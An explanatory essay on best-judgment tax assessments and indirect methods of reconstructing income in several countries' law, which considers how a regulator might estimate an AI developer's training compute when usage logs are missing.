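# Best-judgment tax assessment when records are missing, and whether it could set a compute figure for AI developers

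## Tax records, AI compute and the meaning of best judgment

A best-judgment assessment is a tax bill based on the tax authority's reasonable estimate, made because the taxpayer's own records are missing or unreliable. Most businesses calculate and declare their own tax, and officials check the declaration against the books. When there are no books, the law in many countries lets officials reconstruct the income from whatever evidence remains. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) may face a similar problem. Some legal duties now depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model, and the best evidence is the developer's own logs, which it may not have kept.

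A recent British case, *Parvaiz Akhtar v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), shows how officials make a best-judgment tax assessment. The First-tier Tribunal, which first hears UK tax appeals, decided the case. Akhtar runs an off-licence, a shop that sells alcohol to take away, and also sells groceries, cigarettes and lottery scratch cards. In May 2022 officers of HMRC, the UK tax authority, visited to check his value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales that a business collects from its customers and passes on. The shop's electronic till had no paper roll, so no list of sales existed. Akhtar said he wrote each day's takings in a notebook, but HMRC never saw it. His accountant explained that the sales on each VAT return were the cost of the goods bought plus a markup of 20% to 30%, so the declared figures were estimates too.

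The officers asked Akhtar to buy an ink cartridge for the till and to keep its daily totals, known as z-readings. When they returned in October, he still had no till rolls, and 28 of the z-readings had no date. Bank statements did not help, since the shop took no cards and he banked very little cash. HMRC chose September 2022, the month with the fullest readings, and used 15 of the undated ones to fill in the second half. The till had also recorded an average of more than 25 "no-sales" a day, and almost 200 on some days, where someone had opened the drawer without ringing up a sale. HMRC allowed for five a day and treated most of the rest as unrecorded sales. It left out three implausibly large entries, one of them for £25,000, as keying errors. It then calculated a percentage uplift from the rebuilt month and applied it to the declared sales of every period from December 2019 to March 2023,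 because nothing suggested that the business had changed in between. The bill came to £29,199.19.

Akhtar's side blamed the no-sales on scratch cards and on people from a nearby bus stop who wanted change. But his own accountant counted 1,396 scratch-card transactions in eight weeks, and only 529 unexplained no-sales in the same period. The tribunal reasoned that the scratch-card transactions could not account for the no-sales, and it upheld the bill in full.

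### Return, records, assessment, appeal

That result depends on four parts of ordinary tax procedure. A return is the periodic form on which a business declares its sales and the tax due on them. The duty to keep records requires the business to retain the documents that support the return, so that an officer can check the return against them. An assessment is the tax authority's own statement of the amount due, and an appeal is the taxpayer's challenge to it before an independent tribunal.

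The Court of Appeal's *Rahman v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (2002) explains how UK law combines these for VAT. Regulations require the records and the returns. If a trader fails to provide them, or if a return looks incomplete or incorrect, officials may assess the VAT "to the best of their judgment" and notify the trader. The trader may then appeal against the assessment itself or its amount, provided that he has filed his returns and paid what they show. The first kind of appeal concerns whether officials used the power properly and the second whether the amount is right, so a trader can lose the first and still win a reduction.

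The first hearing matters a great deal because any further appeal can only be on a point of law. When Akhtar sought permission to appeal, his accountant argued that one customer might buy several scratch cards at once, which, on the arithmetic alone, is a fair answer to the tribunal's reasoning. The accountant also produced two wholesale receipts as evidence of the shop's true margins. In the Upper Tribunal's *Application for Permission to Appeal* (2026), Judge Vimal Tilakapala refused permission. The scratch-card argument was about evidence and belonged at the first hearing. The receipts gave recommended retail prices for goods bought on two days in September 2022, and nothing showed that Akhtar had charged those prices.

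### What "best" means

Courts have interpreted "best of their judgment" more loosely than an ordinary reader might expect. In *Argosy Co v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1971), an appeal from Guyana, the Privy Council held that "best" sets no higher standard than normal and acknowledges that an officer's figure may have to contain some guesswork. The Privy Council is the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries. This account of its ruling comes from a short summary in a case digest's entry on *Pegasus Birds Ltd v Commissioners of HM Customs and Excise*, a 2004 Court of Appeal decision.

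Guesswork must still meet minimum standards. *VAEC1420*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, describes best judgment as a reasonable process that need not lead to the best result. Officers must have some material to work from, consider it fairly and reach a figure that is not arbitrary. The manual takes these principles from *Van Boeckel*, a 1980 High Court case, and adds from a later tribunal decision that the arithmetic should be sound and any sample representative.

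*Peppermint Foods Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2022), a First-tier Tribunal case about two Subway sandwich outlets, shows how rough a best-judgment assessment can be. Hot takeaway food carries VAT at the standard rate and most cold takeaway food carries none, so the tax depended on the proportion of sales that were taxable. Till reports for August 2018 put that proportion at 78%. Officers then watched the tills in the shops on one day in October and for part of another in January, and put it at 94%. The assessing officer first billed the company £214,854, based on the higher figure. After the company objected, he accepted that the season might matter and settled on 86%, halfway between the two, which he described as a rough and ready allowance. A later review removed one period that was too old to assess, which left £144,383. The tribunal held that this was best judgment and dismissed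 the appeal.

*Rahman* went further, because the officers had made a plain mistake. They were checking an Indian restaurant whose owner was about to sell it, and in their hurry they counted some drinks purchases twice, once from the invoices and again from the delivery notes. They had projected the restaurant's total sales from its drinks, so the error affected the whole calculation. Correcting it, along with a smaller mistake over spirits, cut the bill from £17,249 to £7,316. The owner argued that an assessment more than double the right amount could not be anyone's best judgment. The Court of Appeal disagreed, since the mistake was consistent with an honest and genuine attempt to reach a reasoned figure, and the assessment stood at the lower amount. "Best" therefore describes the quality of the officer's attempt, and the tribunal can correct the figure if it is wrong.

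### Who has to prove what

The party with the burden of proof on a disputed fact must convince the court of it or lose. Suppose a man sues a dry cleaner for losing his coat, and the cleaner replies that the man never brought one in. The man has no ticket. If the judge hears them both and cannot tell who is right, the man loses, because he had to prove that he had handed the coat over.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from a given fact until the other side disproves it. For example, if a landlord proves that she addressed, stamped and posted a letter to her tenant, a court may conclude that it arrived, even without direct evidence of delivery. The tenant can defeat that conclusion by showing, say, that the post office sent the letter back, but not merely by pointing out that nobody saw it arrive.

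A best-judgment assessment puts the taxpayer in much the same position as the tenant. In *Peppermint Foods* the First-tier Tribunal said that HMRC must first show that it made a valid assessment, and the company must then show that the assessment is wrong, each on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). In *Bi-Flex Caribbean Ltd v Board of Inland Revenue* (1990), the Privy Council had already explained what the taxpayer must show. Lord Lowry accepted that such assessments contain guesswork and are almost bound to be inaccurate. He said they stand until the taxpayer shows both that they are wrong and what the correction should be, because the facts are peculiarly within the taxpayer's knowledge.

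The duty to supply a correction is the harder part, and traders sometimes miss it. The director of Peppermint Foods told the tribunal he had not realised he needed to answer HMRC's percentages with his own figures. Akhtar called no witnesses at his first hearing.

A better-prepared business can overturn an estimate even with thin records. In the First-tier Tribunal case *Brough East Yorkshire Limited v HMRC* (2021), the company ran a takeaway with a cash drawer instead of a till, and the sales manager threw away the order slips because they got covered in grease. HMRC's officers counted £1,656.91 in takings on one Friday in March 2017, compared with an average of about £1,083 for earlier Fridays, and inferred that the takeaway had been hiding cash. But the business still had daily totals of its takings, and four witnesses explained them. They pointed to a 28% price rise the month before and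 about 1,500 new menus that the family had delivered to local homes. The company also argued that HMRC's method, even with its uplift, produced a smaller share of cash sales (35.15%) than the takeaway had declared (39.63%). The tribunal found that the company had displaced the estimate, and it set the estimate aside.

### Compute and the logs that record it

Developers train and run large AI models on chips called accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to make a model, and it exceeds 10²⁵ for the largest models.

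A chip seldom reaches its advertised peak speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips to finish. Its utilisation is the average share of peak speed that it achieves. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak but averages 4 × 10¹⁴ over a training run has a utilisation of 40%. Ten thousand such chips would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. At 80% utilisation they would need about half as long, so the number of chips and the number of days are not enough to estimate the total closely.

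A usage log closes that gap by recording which job ran on an accelerator, when the job started and ended, and often how heavily the chip was used. A complete set of logs for a training run documents its compute, just as the missing paper roll would have documented Akhtar's sales.

Compute thresholds give regulators a reason to want such logs. These are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models. A finished model is a very large file of numbers, and an outsider cannot tell from it how many operations went into producing it or how many abandoned runs came before it. The developer declares a figure, much as a trader declares sales, and a regulator needs the underlying records to check it.

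Tax authorities justify estimation on similar grounds. The OECD's *Strengthening Tax Audit Capabilities* (2006), a note on audit practice in a dozen countries, explains that auditors need indirect methods, which estimate income from circumstantial evidence such as deposits, purchases or wealth, because some income is easy to conceal, no third party reports it, and the books may be poor or missing. Compute fits this description only partly. A hall full of accelerators is hard to hide, and chip sellers, cloud providers and power companies all have invoices. But the operator can much more easily hide what the accelerators were doing on a given night, which often no one else knows.

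Suppose a regulator asks for the logs of a training run, and the developer has none or has files that nobody can interpret. May the regulator use its own compute figure instead, estimated from chips, time and electricity? If so, must the regulator prove that figure, or must the developer disprove it?

Tax authorities can estimate the amount owed without first deciding whether the records were lost innocently. In Akhtar's case the First-tier Tribunal noted that HMRC alleged no dishonesty or deliberate behaviour, and he still owed the full sum. The OECD note does tell auditors to find out whether books ever existed and, if someone destroyed them, who did it, why and when. But it lists the absence of books as a reason to use an indirect method, whatever the auditors find. Penalties are handled separately. HMRC sent the Brough takeaway a penalty of £25,531.38 two months after the assessment,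 and both sides agreed that the penalty was not before the tribunal. Fault did affect how far back HMRC could go, since it relied on deliberate conduct to assess periods well beyond the usual four years.

Applied to compute, the same approach would let a regulator estimate a training run's compute without first proving a motive, whether the logs were lost to a routine deletion schedule, a storage failure or a manager's instructions. However, a developer whose disks failed would face the same estimate as one that wiped them on purpose, and might have just as little evidence left to contest it.

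## When a tax authority may replace the taxpayer's figures

A tax authority needs a legal ground to replace a taxpayer's figures with its own estimate. The usual grounds are that the taxpayer filed no return, has no records, or reported figures that look wrong. British, American, German and Indian law all have some version of these grounds, but they differ on how much suspicion officials need and whether officials may choose not to estimate.

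### United Kingdom

Section 73 of the VAT Act 1994 sets out the British grounds for VAT, which are the same as in *Rahman*: missing returns, missing records, or returns that appear incomplete or incorrect. The last ground is the widest because it can apply when no document is missing. Taxation's *Wholesale Clearance UK Ltd (TC5027)* (2016) describes a case in which an officer compared a company's accounts with its VAT returns for three years and found more sales in the accounts. He assessed £27,768, which fell to £17,614 because most of the first year was outside the four-year time limit. The company's accountant, who might have explained the difference, was unavailable after a personal tragedy.

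Since the statute says "may", HMRC can decide not to assess. *VAEC1111*, another page of HMRC's internal manual, tells officers that they will normally assess anyway, and that they should not decline to do so just because the result feels unfair.

Section 73 also lets HMRC ask a trader to account for goods that he obtained for the business. If he cannot prove that he sold them, still has them, exported them or lost them, HMRC may charge VAT as though he had sold them. The equivalent rule for AI would cover accelerators that a developer bought and can no longer account for.

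### United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, concedes in *Examination of Income* (2025), a chapter of its audit manual, that neither the tax code nor the regulations specifically authorise indirect methods of computing income. Its authority to use them comes from two sections of the code and the court decisions that apply those sections. Section 6001 requires taxpayers to keep adequate records. Under section 446(b), if a taxpayer has no regular accounting method, or has one that does not clearly reflect income, the IRS may compute the income by a method that, in its opinion, clearly reflects it.

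Journal of Accountancy's *Underreported Income* (2002) gives an example of how the two sections work together. Robert Bacon owned a company that ran a restaurant and bar. He and his wife Barbara deposited several million dollars more in their joint bank account than they reported as taxable income, and their accounting records did not show where the extra money came from. The IRS reconstructed their income from the deposits. Barbara Bacon appealed, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the IRS. Because the couple had not kept the records needed to determine their tax, the IRS could use any reasonable method.

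Congress restricted the power in 1998. Four years earlier, the IRS had started training its auditors to consider whether a person's income and spending were roughly in proportion. Taxpayers, tax professionals and members of Congress complained that audits had become intrusive, according to *Tax Administration* (1997), a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Section 7602(e), passed in response, bars the IRS from using "financial status or economic reality examination techniques" to look for unreported income unless it already has a reasonable indication that such income is likely. In practice these techniques are the indirect methods.

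The restriction in section 7602(e) does not stop auditors from asking for records. In *Economic Reality Examination* (2003), the IRS lawyer Peter Reilly considered returns picked at random for a research programme, which the IRS had no reason to doubt. He concluded that auditors could request personal and business bank records in their first letter, because the IRS was not yet determining whether unreported income existed. He added that the section does not cover direct methods, such as tracing a particular payment from a known source into the taxpayer's account. A compute regulator under a similar rule could ask any developer for its power bills, but would need some sign of undeclared compute before it estimated a total from them.

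The IRS manual takes the same approach. An ordinary audit of a business return includes standard checks, such as a review of the bank accounts. Auditors can make these checks without prior suspicion. Even when a business has produced books, they can move on to a full indirect method if they find unexplained deposits or the books do not match the return. They must first write down the evidence that makes unreported income likely and their reasons for choosing that method.

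Section 7602(e) is a fairly mild restriction for businesses, since the standard checks can supply the indication it requires. Its wording is also vague. *Memoirs of the Last Century*, a post on the tax-procedure blog Procedurally Taxing, quotes the test and adds, "Whatever that means."

### Germany

Under section 158 of Germany's Fiscal Code, the general statute on tax procedure, the tax office must presume that books which meet the formal rules are correct. According to a federal finance ministry letter of March 2024 (BMF 2024), a business can lose that presumption if a cross-check or other information makes it unlikely that the declared result matches reality, or if the business fails to supply its digital records through a standard interface, a fixed format for handing data to the tax office.

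Under section 162, a tax office that cannot determine the tax base "shall estimate it", in LawEuro's translation, *I. General provisions*. This applies in particular to taxpayers who will not explain their figures, who cannot produce the records they had to keep, or whose books are unusable under section 158. A handbook from the publisher Haufe stresses that the office must estimate, and has no discretion, once its inquiries can go no further. The taxpayer can still dispute whether that point was reached.

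Much of the litigation concerns books that exist but break a formal rule. In November 2024 the finance court of Lower Saxony ruled against a tax office, which then asked the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, for permission to appeal. The tax office relied on defects in the taxpayer's records, and the dispute also involved missing invoice numbers and cash box standards. But the lower court had found no reason to doubt that the books included all the business's receipts. The Federal Fiscal Court refused permission in its order of 19 November 2025, IX B 121/24 (BFH, 2025). It restated its settled rule that formal defects justify an estimate only so far as they give reason to doubt that the result is correct. Since there was no such doubt in this case, it did not need to decide how a business must run a cash box.

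Some formal defects raise that doubt by their nature. In BFH's *Urteil vom 18. Juni 2025, X R 19/21* (2025), the same court held that where a business deals mainly in cash, faults in the till records can discredit its entire books. A July 2025 judgment of the court concerned an electronic till that let staff cancel sales but left the cancellations out of its daily reports, which had dates and totals but no consecutive numbers. According to *Steuerschätzung bei fehlenden Stornobuchungen in den Tagesabschlüssen* (2026), from the German taxpayers' association Bund der Steuerzahler, the court accepted that missing cancellations can permit an estimate, and the parties still disputed the amount. The distinction is sensible because a business can lose an invoice number and still record every sale, while a cancellation that leaves no trace can be used to hide a real sale.

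The interface rule is harder to reconcile with the November order. As worded, it applies even when there is no doubt about the figures, and read together with section 162 it would oblige the tax office to estimate them solely because a file was in the wrong format. The November order concerned tax for 2013, and the court did not address the interface rule.

Usage logs could easily have both kinds of defect. A log with a few missing job numbers might still agree with the developer's total, and the total would then stand under the German test. If staff could delete whole jobs without a trace, the total would be in doubt.

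### India

Indian law uses the name itself. Section 271 of the Income-tax Act 2025, in the Income Tax Department's *Best judgment assessment* (2026), applies after any of three defaults:

- The taxpayer fails to file a required return.
- The taxpayer ignores a notice to produce accounts or information, or a direction to have the accounts audited.
- The taxpayer files a return but ignores a notice that the officer issues while examining it.

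After any of these, the officer "shall" assess the income to the best of his judgment. He must consider all the relevant material he has gathered and hear the taxpayer. He must normally also serve a notice inviting the taxpayer to show why the assessment should not go ahead, but he can omit the notice if he has already demanded a return or accounts under section 268.

These triggers all involve a taxpayer failing to do something that the law or an officer demanded. Doubts about the books fall under section 276, which appears in *Method of accounting*, a page from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI). Under that section, an officer who is not satisfied that the accounts are correct or complete "may" use the section 271 procedure. Indian officers therefore must make an estimate when the taxpayer disobeyed, as in Germany, but can choose whether to make one when the taxpayer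 merely kept poor books, as in Britain.

As an intermediate step, an officer who doubts the accounts may order an independent audit under section 268, set out in the Income Tax Department's *Inquiry before assessment* (2026). The officer must first hear the taxpayer and get a senior official's approval. A senior official chooses the accountant, the government pays, and the report is due within six months. Refusing the audit is one of the defaults that lead to a best-judgment assessment.

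According to the Income Tax Department's *Notes on Clauses* (2026), the 2025 Act governs tax rates from tax year 2026–27, while the Income-tax Act of 1961 still governs assessment year 2026–27, which covers income from the year before. In a seminar for accountants, Wadhwa (2026) described the 1961 Act's best-judgment provision, section 144, as substantially retained.

### Books that a business never kept

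If a business never kept books, its breach of the record-keeping duty is itself a ground for the estimate. The breach also weakens the business's later arguments, as happened to two Florida gamblers in the Fifth Circuit case *Heyman v. United States* (1974).

State officers investigating illegal lotteries had seized betting slips and summary sheets from Charles Heyman and George Golden. They showed the papers to an IRS agent, who calculated the average daily betting for the short time the papers covered and projected it across the whole period in question. A state court later ordered the officers to return the papers, which they had already destroyed. Both men argued that they could no longer prove the tax bills wrong and should not have to.

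The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument. The seized papers covered only a brief span, so even if they had survived, they could not have shown what the men took on other days. The daily record of bets that tax regulations required could have shown this, but neither man had kept one. The judges left open whether lost papers could ever relieve a taxpayer of the burden of proof, writing only, "If that argument could ever have validity, it has none here."

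The duty to keep records also covers how a business stores them. If a business moves its books into electronic storage, the IRS manual requires the system to have reasonable controls to prevent and detect unauthorised changes and deletions, and to produce legible copies on request. A business whose system does not meet these requirements breaches section 6001, even if it recorded every sale at the time.

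### Books lost by accident

A tax authority may estimate even when the records were lost by accident. The German statute covers a taxpayer who "cannot furnish" the records, whatever the reason. HMRC's *VAEC1450* tells officers that they are fully justified in assessing a business that is "unable or unwilling" to give them the information they want. Officers also need not do the taxpayer's work through exhaustive investigations, a principle that HMRC takes from the *Van Boeckel* case.

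The loss of records can still affect the taxpayer's right to a fair chance to reply, especially if the tax authority lost them. Ricardo Santos owned the Ace Theater in San Juan, the Philippines. A revenue agent took his books, counted the tickets sold between January 1947 and July 1948, and calculated that he owed 14,233 pesos in amusement tax, of which he had paid 10,841. The tax bureau could not find the books when Santos asked to examine them to show the agent's mistakes. It confirmed the bill anyway, and the Court of Tax Appeals upheld it.

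In *Ricardo S. Santos vs. Hon. Mariano Nable* (1961), the Supreme Court of the Philippines set aside the decision against Santos. The government argued that courts should presume its officials had done their duty properly, and that Santos could have brought copies of the lost books. The court accepted that the agent had acted in good faith and that the burden of proof lay on the taxpayer. But Santos was willing to meet that burden, and the bureau had deprived him of the best means of doing so. The court sent the case back to give him a last chance to prove his claims, even with secondary evidence, meaning copies or other proof of what a missing document contained.

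Officials had lost or destroyed the papers in all three men's cases, but Santos won a new hearing while Heyman and Golden lost. Santos had kept full books, and the authority billing him had lost them. Heyman and Golden, both gamblers, had never made the records that mattered, and the federal government had no part in destroying the rest. A business whose own storage room burns down did keep its books, as Santos did, but no official is to blame for the loss. Neither decision would stop the authority from estimating the business's income, and *Santos* supports letting the business rebuild its evidence from other sources.

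### Books destroyed on purpose

Deliberate destruction of records does not give the authority a separate power to estimate either. The IRS manual gives auditors the same instructions on this point as the OECD note. It also warns them about "zapper" programs, which selectively delete sales from electronic tills. An auditor who finds one has good reason to suspect unreported income, which satisfies section 7602(e).

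Motive has more influence on the size of the estimate. The facts seldom support only one figure, so the authority has to choose from a range of reasonable ones. A German practitioners' guide from Erich Schmidt Verlag warns that tax offices regularly use the full range, including its upper end, against an uncooperative taxpayer. HMRC also lets its officers make higher-range estimates when information is lacking, but not only for dishonest traders, so a business that lost its records innocently may face one.

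A trader might also prefer paying a low estimate to filing an honest return. To deter one form of this, section 73 lets HMRC set a higher assessment than it otherwise would when a trader has failed to file a return, paid HMRC's estimate, and then failed to file again. A developer could have the same incentive if it expected the regulator's compute figure to be lower than the true one.

### What the taxpayer can still bring

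A taxpayer who has lost the books can still contest the figure. HMRC accepts that a business may disprove an assessment by providing further information or by reconstructing its records. According to Tax Adviser's *Investigating underpaid VAT*, UK officers usually discuss their concerns before they assess, so a retailer has an early chance to explain the gap between purchases and declared sales. Staff discounts, waste and out-of-date stock can account for part of the gap.

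According to the Journal of Accountancy, an American taxpayer with inadequate records may reconstruct income from bank deposits or markups, as an IRS auditor would. Under the IRS manual, auditors should also consider credible oral testimony, for example about a cash gift from a relative, and check it with other people where appropriate. For a loan, they should look for the application and the record of payment. Banks, payment companies and internet hosting providers may also hold useful records, and a taxpayer can sign a form authorising them to give information directly to the auditor.

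Testimony without supporting evidence is much weaker. Golden said that some of the bets on his slips were not his own, because he had only passed them on to other bookmakers. He had no other evidence, and the Fifth Circuit held that his word was not enough. The Brough takeaway's witnesses had daily totals to support their testimony.

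## Reconstructing income from deposits, spending and wealth

The IRS manual describes five formal indirect methods for an auditor who has grounds to estimate income. The markup method and the unit-and-volume method start from the goods or services that a business sells. The other three rely on the premise that whatever a person receives in a year must be deposited, spent, used to repay debts or kept as cash. The auditor traces as much of this money as possible, subtracts the part that was not taxable, such as loans and gifts, and compares the remainder with the income reported on the return.

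Evidence from deposits, spending and wealth can support more than one conclusion. A $5,000 deposit might be a week's takings or a loan from a brother, so much of the auditor's work is ruling out innocent explanations.

### Source and application of funds

This method compares the money a taxpayer had with the money the taxpayer used. Sources include reported income, gifts and other untaxed receipts, new loans, and any fall in a bank balance. Applications include business costs, living costs, purchases of property or equipment, loan repayments, and any rise in bank balances or cash. The formula is:

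unreported income = total applications − total known sources

A business that deducts $8,000 in depreciation on its van has not paid anyone $8,000 that year, so the auditor counts the deduction as a source of funds to cancel it out. The auditor leaves unreported income off the list of sources, even any he already knows about, because the aim is to find out how much spending the declared sources fail to cover.

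Auditors generally draft a rough version of this calculation from the tax return before they first interview the taxpayer, according to the University of Illinois Tax School's *Schedule C Audit Issues* (2010), a workbook for tax practitioners. The draft can fill gaps in the household's living costs with government statistics on average spending, but the formal method, if they later use it, relies on actual costs. The IRS does not want its auditors to close a disputed case while the adjustment still depends on estimated living costs.

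The method suits taxpayers whose spending looks too high for their reported income, and businesses that pay their costs directly from the day's takings. The Supreme Court approved it in *United States v. Johnson* (1943). Johnson owned a concealed network of gambling houses, which had destroyed the few records they kept. In three of the years at issue, his personal spending exceeded his income plus the savings he had declared.

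This method depends on the auditor finding the spending. If a taxpayer takes cash from customers and spends it on holidays that leave no records, neither the receipt nor the spending enters the calculation, and the estimate comes out too low. The other two money methods also miss such cash. The IRS recommends the markup or unit-and-volume method for these cases, because business purchases, such as a restaurant's flour and meat, are easier to trace than the owner's personal spending.

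### Bank deposits and cash expenditures

The second method starts from bank statements, which come from a third party and are hard for the taxpayer to alter. Its premise is that a person can do only three things with money: deposit it, spend it or hoard it. The IRS's *Methods of Proof* (2024), the manual's chapter for criminal investigators, puts the theory in these terms. The auditor therefore adds up the deposits, the cash spending that never passed through a bank, and any growth in the cash the taxpayer holds:

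gross receipts = deposits − untaxed deposits + costs, purchases and debts paid in cash + increase in cash held − untaxed cash used for any of these

Suppose a shopkeeper reports receipts of $210,000, and an auditor finds the following.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deposits in all accounts, business and personal | $300,000 |
| Less transfers between accounts and loans | −$60,000 |
| Plus business costs paid in cash | +$35,000 |
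| Plus living costs paid in cash | +$25,000 |
| Plus increase in cash held | +$5,000 |
| Less untaxed cash, such as a gift, that paid for some of these | −$10,000 |
| Gross receipts | $295,000 |
| Receipts on the return | $210,000 |
| Unreported receipts | $85,000 |

The auditor subtracts the $60,000 because moving money from a savings account to a current account creates a second deposit but no income, and a loan is not income either. A regulator that estimated training compute from total chip time would similarly need to subtract the hours the chips spent serving customers.

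The auditor works out the $35,000 of cash costs by elimination. Suppose the return claims $150,000 in business costs, of which $10,000 is depreciation. If checks and cards account for $105,000 of the rest, the shopkeeper must have paid the other $35,000 in cash. If he says he never spent it, he has claimed $35,000 in costs that did not exist, and his taxable income rises by that amount.

A calculation that left out cash spending would miss most of the gap. Subtracting the untaxed deposits leaves a bank total of $240,000, only $30,000 more than the shopkeeper reported. The other $55,000 is cash that never reached the bank, and the IRS regards a calculation without it as incomplete.

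A taxpayer can also deposit the same cash twice. The Justice Department's *Bank Deposits* (2001), from its manual for tax prosecutors, gives the example of a taxpayer who earns $25,000 and deposits all of it, including $10,000 in cash. During the year he withdraws $7,000 in cash and redeposits it, so his deposits total $32,000, or $7,000 more than he earned. The investigator must subtract such withdrawals unless there is evidence that the cash was not redeposited, for instance because every cash deposit came before the first withdrawal.

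Businesses that use accrual accounting, which records a sale when it happens and not when the customer pays, need further adjustments. The auditor adds any rise in what customers owe the business, because those sales are income that has not yet reached the bank. The auditor also subtracts any rise in what the business owes its suppliers, because the return already counts those purchases as costs and they would otherwise look like cash payments.

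The method works best for a business that banks its takings regularly (Akhtar's off-licence did not) and pays most of its bills by check or card. The auditor does not need to check every expense, because overstated costs show up in the total. Annual totals can mislead, because a trader who has deposited more than he plans to report can stop making deposits in the last weeks of the year. The IRS therefore suggests also comparing deposits with recorded sales over weeks or months.

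### When a deposit counts as income

Leon Gleckman, the president of a finance company in St Paul, Minnesota, paid $49.02 in income tax for 1929. He kept no business accounts. That year he and his wife deposited $156,822.06 in two banks. A government auditor and an accountant from Gleckman's company spent several weeks tracing the deposits to their sources. At his trial for tax evasion, the government accepted that $63,915.48 came from loans, share dealings, rents and salary, which left $92,906.58 unexplained. After adding other unexplained receipts, its accountants put his tax for the year at $30,174.

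Gleckman argued that the unexplained deposits could just as well have come from untaxed transactions. In *Gleckman v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit agreed that a deposit alone does not prove that tax is owed on it. But it held that deposits were strong evidence of income when a man with a lucrative business received money and banked it month after month.

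The evidence that Gleckman ran a business was indirect. Alcohol sales were illegal in the United States at the time, and he had begun filing returns only after he heard that profits from illegal liquor were taxable. He had described himself to a bank as a merchant. His 1930 return included "income from business", which he had calculated as a percentage of his bank deposits, and this made it hard to argue that the deposits were unrelated to a business.

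American courts have since settled on four conditions for using deposits as proof:

- The taxpayer had a business or another source of income.
- The taxpayer made regular deposits into accounts that he controlled.
- Investigators made a proper effort to separate income from other deposits.
- The deposits that remain unexplained look like income, for example in their size and timing.

Later cases show how much investigation is enough. In a prosecution of the owners of a Catskill Mountains resort hotel, about $8.6 million of the alleged income over three years came from unidentified deposits. Investigators had checked nearly every item above $1,000 and a random sample of 1,447 smaller ones, and almost all of these were income. Nearly every small check had a room number circled on the back. The appeal court thought further checking would have added little.

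In *Kirsch v. United States* (1949), by contrast, the agent knew that some of the deposits were not income but treated them all as income, leaving the taxpayer to show otherwise. The Eighth Circuit reversed the conviction. An auditor can also allow for doubt by using the lower estimate. One personal injury lawyer deposited about $39,000 in checks that nobody could identify. His fee was either a fifth or a third of what his clients recovered, and the government counted only a fifth of the total as his income. The Justice Department cites all three cases.

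### Net worth

Net worth is what a person owns minus what that person owes. If it goes up during a year in which the person also paid for food, rent and holidays, the money for both must have come from somewhere. The net worth method adds the two together and removes whatever was not taxable:

income = closing net worth − opening net worth + living costs and other non-deductible spending − untaxed receipts

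Suppose a café owner starts the year with assets of $200,000 and debts of $80,000, so her net worth is $120,000. She ends it with assets of $240,000 and debts of $60,000, so her net worth has risen by $60,000. She spent $45,000 on living costs and received a $15,000 gift. Her income was therefore 60,000 + 45,000 − 15,000 = $90,000. If she reported $50,000, the method implies $40,000 of unreported income, before any deductions she failed to claim.

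The auditor values every asset at what it cost. If the café owner's flat gained $30,000 in market value during the year, her net worth for this purpose would stay the same, because she would not have received the gain and would owe no tax on it.

The net worth method gives the same answer as comparing sources of money with applications. The café owner used $105,000, adding $60,000 to her wealth and spending $45,000 on living costs. Her known sources were her reported $50,000 and the $15,000 gift, which again leaves $40,000 unexplained. The Justice Department's *Expenditures* (2001) treats the net worth method and the expenditures method, the prosecutors' version of source and application, as essentially the same. Investigators choose between them according to where the money went. The net worth method is clearer when the taxpayer bought property or shares, and the expenditures method is clearer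 when the taxpayer spent the money on travel, meals and gifts and has few assets to show for it.

The IRS recommends that auditors use the net worth method when the audit covers two or more years, the taxpayer's assets and debts changed a great deal, and the books are missing or inadequate. It takes far more work than the other four methods because the auditor has to reconstruct the taxpayer's whole financial position. It is also the only one of the five that an auditor needs a manager's agreement to start, unless criminal investigators have asked for it.

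An error in the opening figure changes the income estimate by the same amount. If the auditor overlooked $30,000 of savings bonds that the café owner already held in January, but counted them in December, $30,000 of her apparent $40,000 shortfall would be old savings. If the auditor credited her in January with bonds she did not have, the mistake would hide real income. Some shops also report their stock at retail price instead of cost, which inflates their apparent income if the stock grows during the year.

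Getting the opening figure right can take a lot of searching. In one prosecution that the IRS uses as an example for its investigators, the agent contacted 47 banks, 71 brokerage firms and 13 lenders, searched property records in several counties and interviewed friends and relatives.

### The safeguards in *Holland*

In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court set conditions for using the net worth method in criminal trials. Marion Holland and his wife bought a hotel, bar and restaurant in 1946. Over three years they reported $31,265.92 in taxable income, while their apparent net worth rose by $113,185.32. A jury convicted them of evading tax for 1948, when their net worth grew by about $32,000 but they reported $10,211 in income.

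The court upheld the convictions, but it called the method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that judges must examine its use closely. Prosecutors had first used it against gangsters such as Al Capone and were now using it in ordinary tax cases. The court noted that an honest person may be unable to recount years of finances, and that a steady rise in wealth may be hard to assign to the year on trial. It also warned that jurors who see a large gap on a chart may assume that the gap proves a crime.

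Its first safeguard is that the government must establish the taxpayer's opening net worth with reasonable certainty, though not exactly. The government credited the Hollands with $29,650 in shares and $2,153.09 in cash at the start of 1946. The couple said they had owned far more, and most of the trial concerned that claim.

The government must also show that the increase came from taxable income. Proof of a likely source is enough, and the Hollands' hotel was an obvious one. Its business appeared to be growing, yet the Hollands reported roughly a quarter of the profits the previous owner had declared for a comparable period. They had destroyed the cash register tapes. In 1948 they took more than $12,500 from the till for living costs and restaurant supplies without entering it in the books. Even if the whole increase in their wealth that year had come from the hotel, its earnings would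 have reached only 73% of the previous owner's figure.

In *United States v. Massei* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove a likely source of the income if the evidence rules out every possible untaxed source. This is harder than proving a likely source, since the government must exclude every gift, loan and inheritance.

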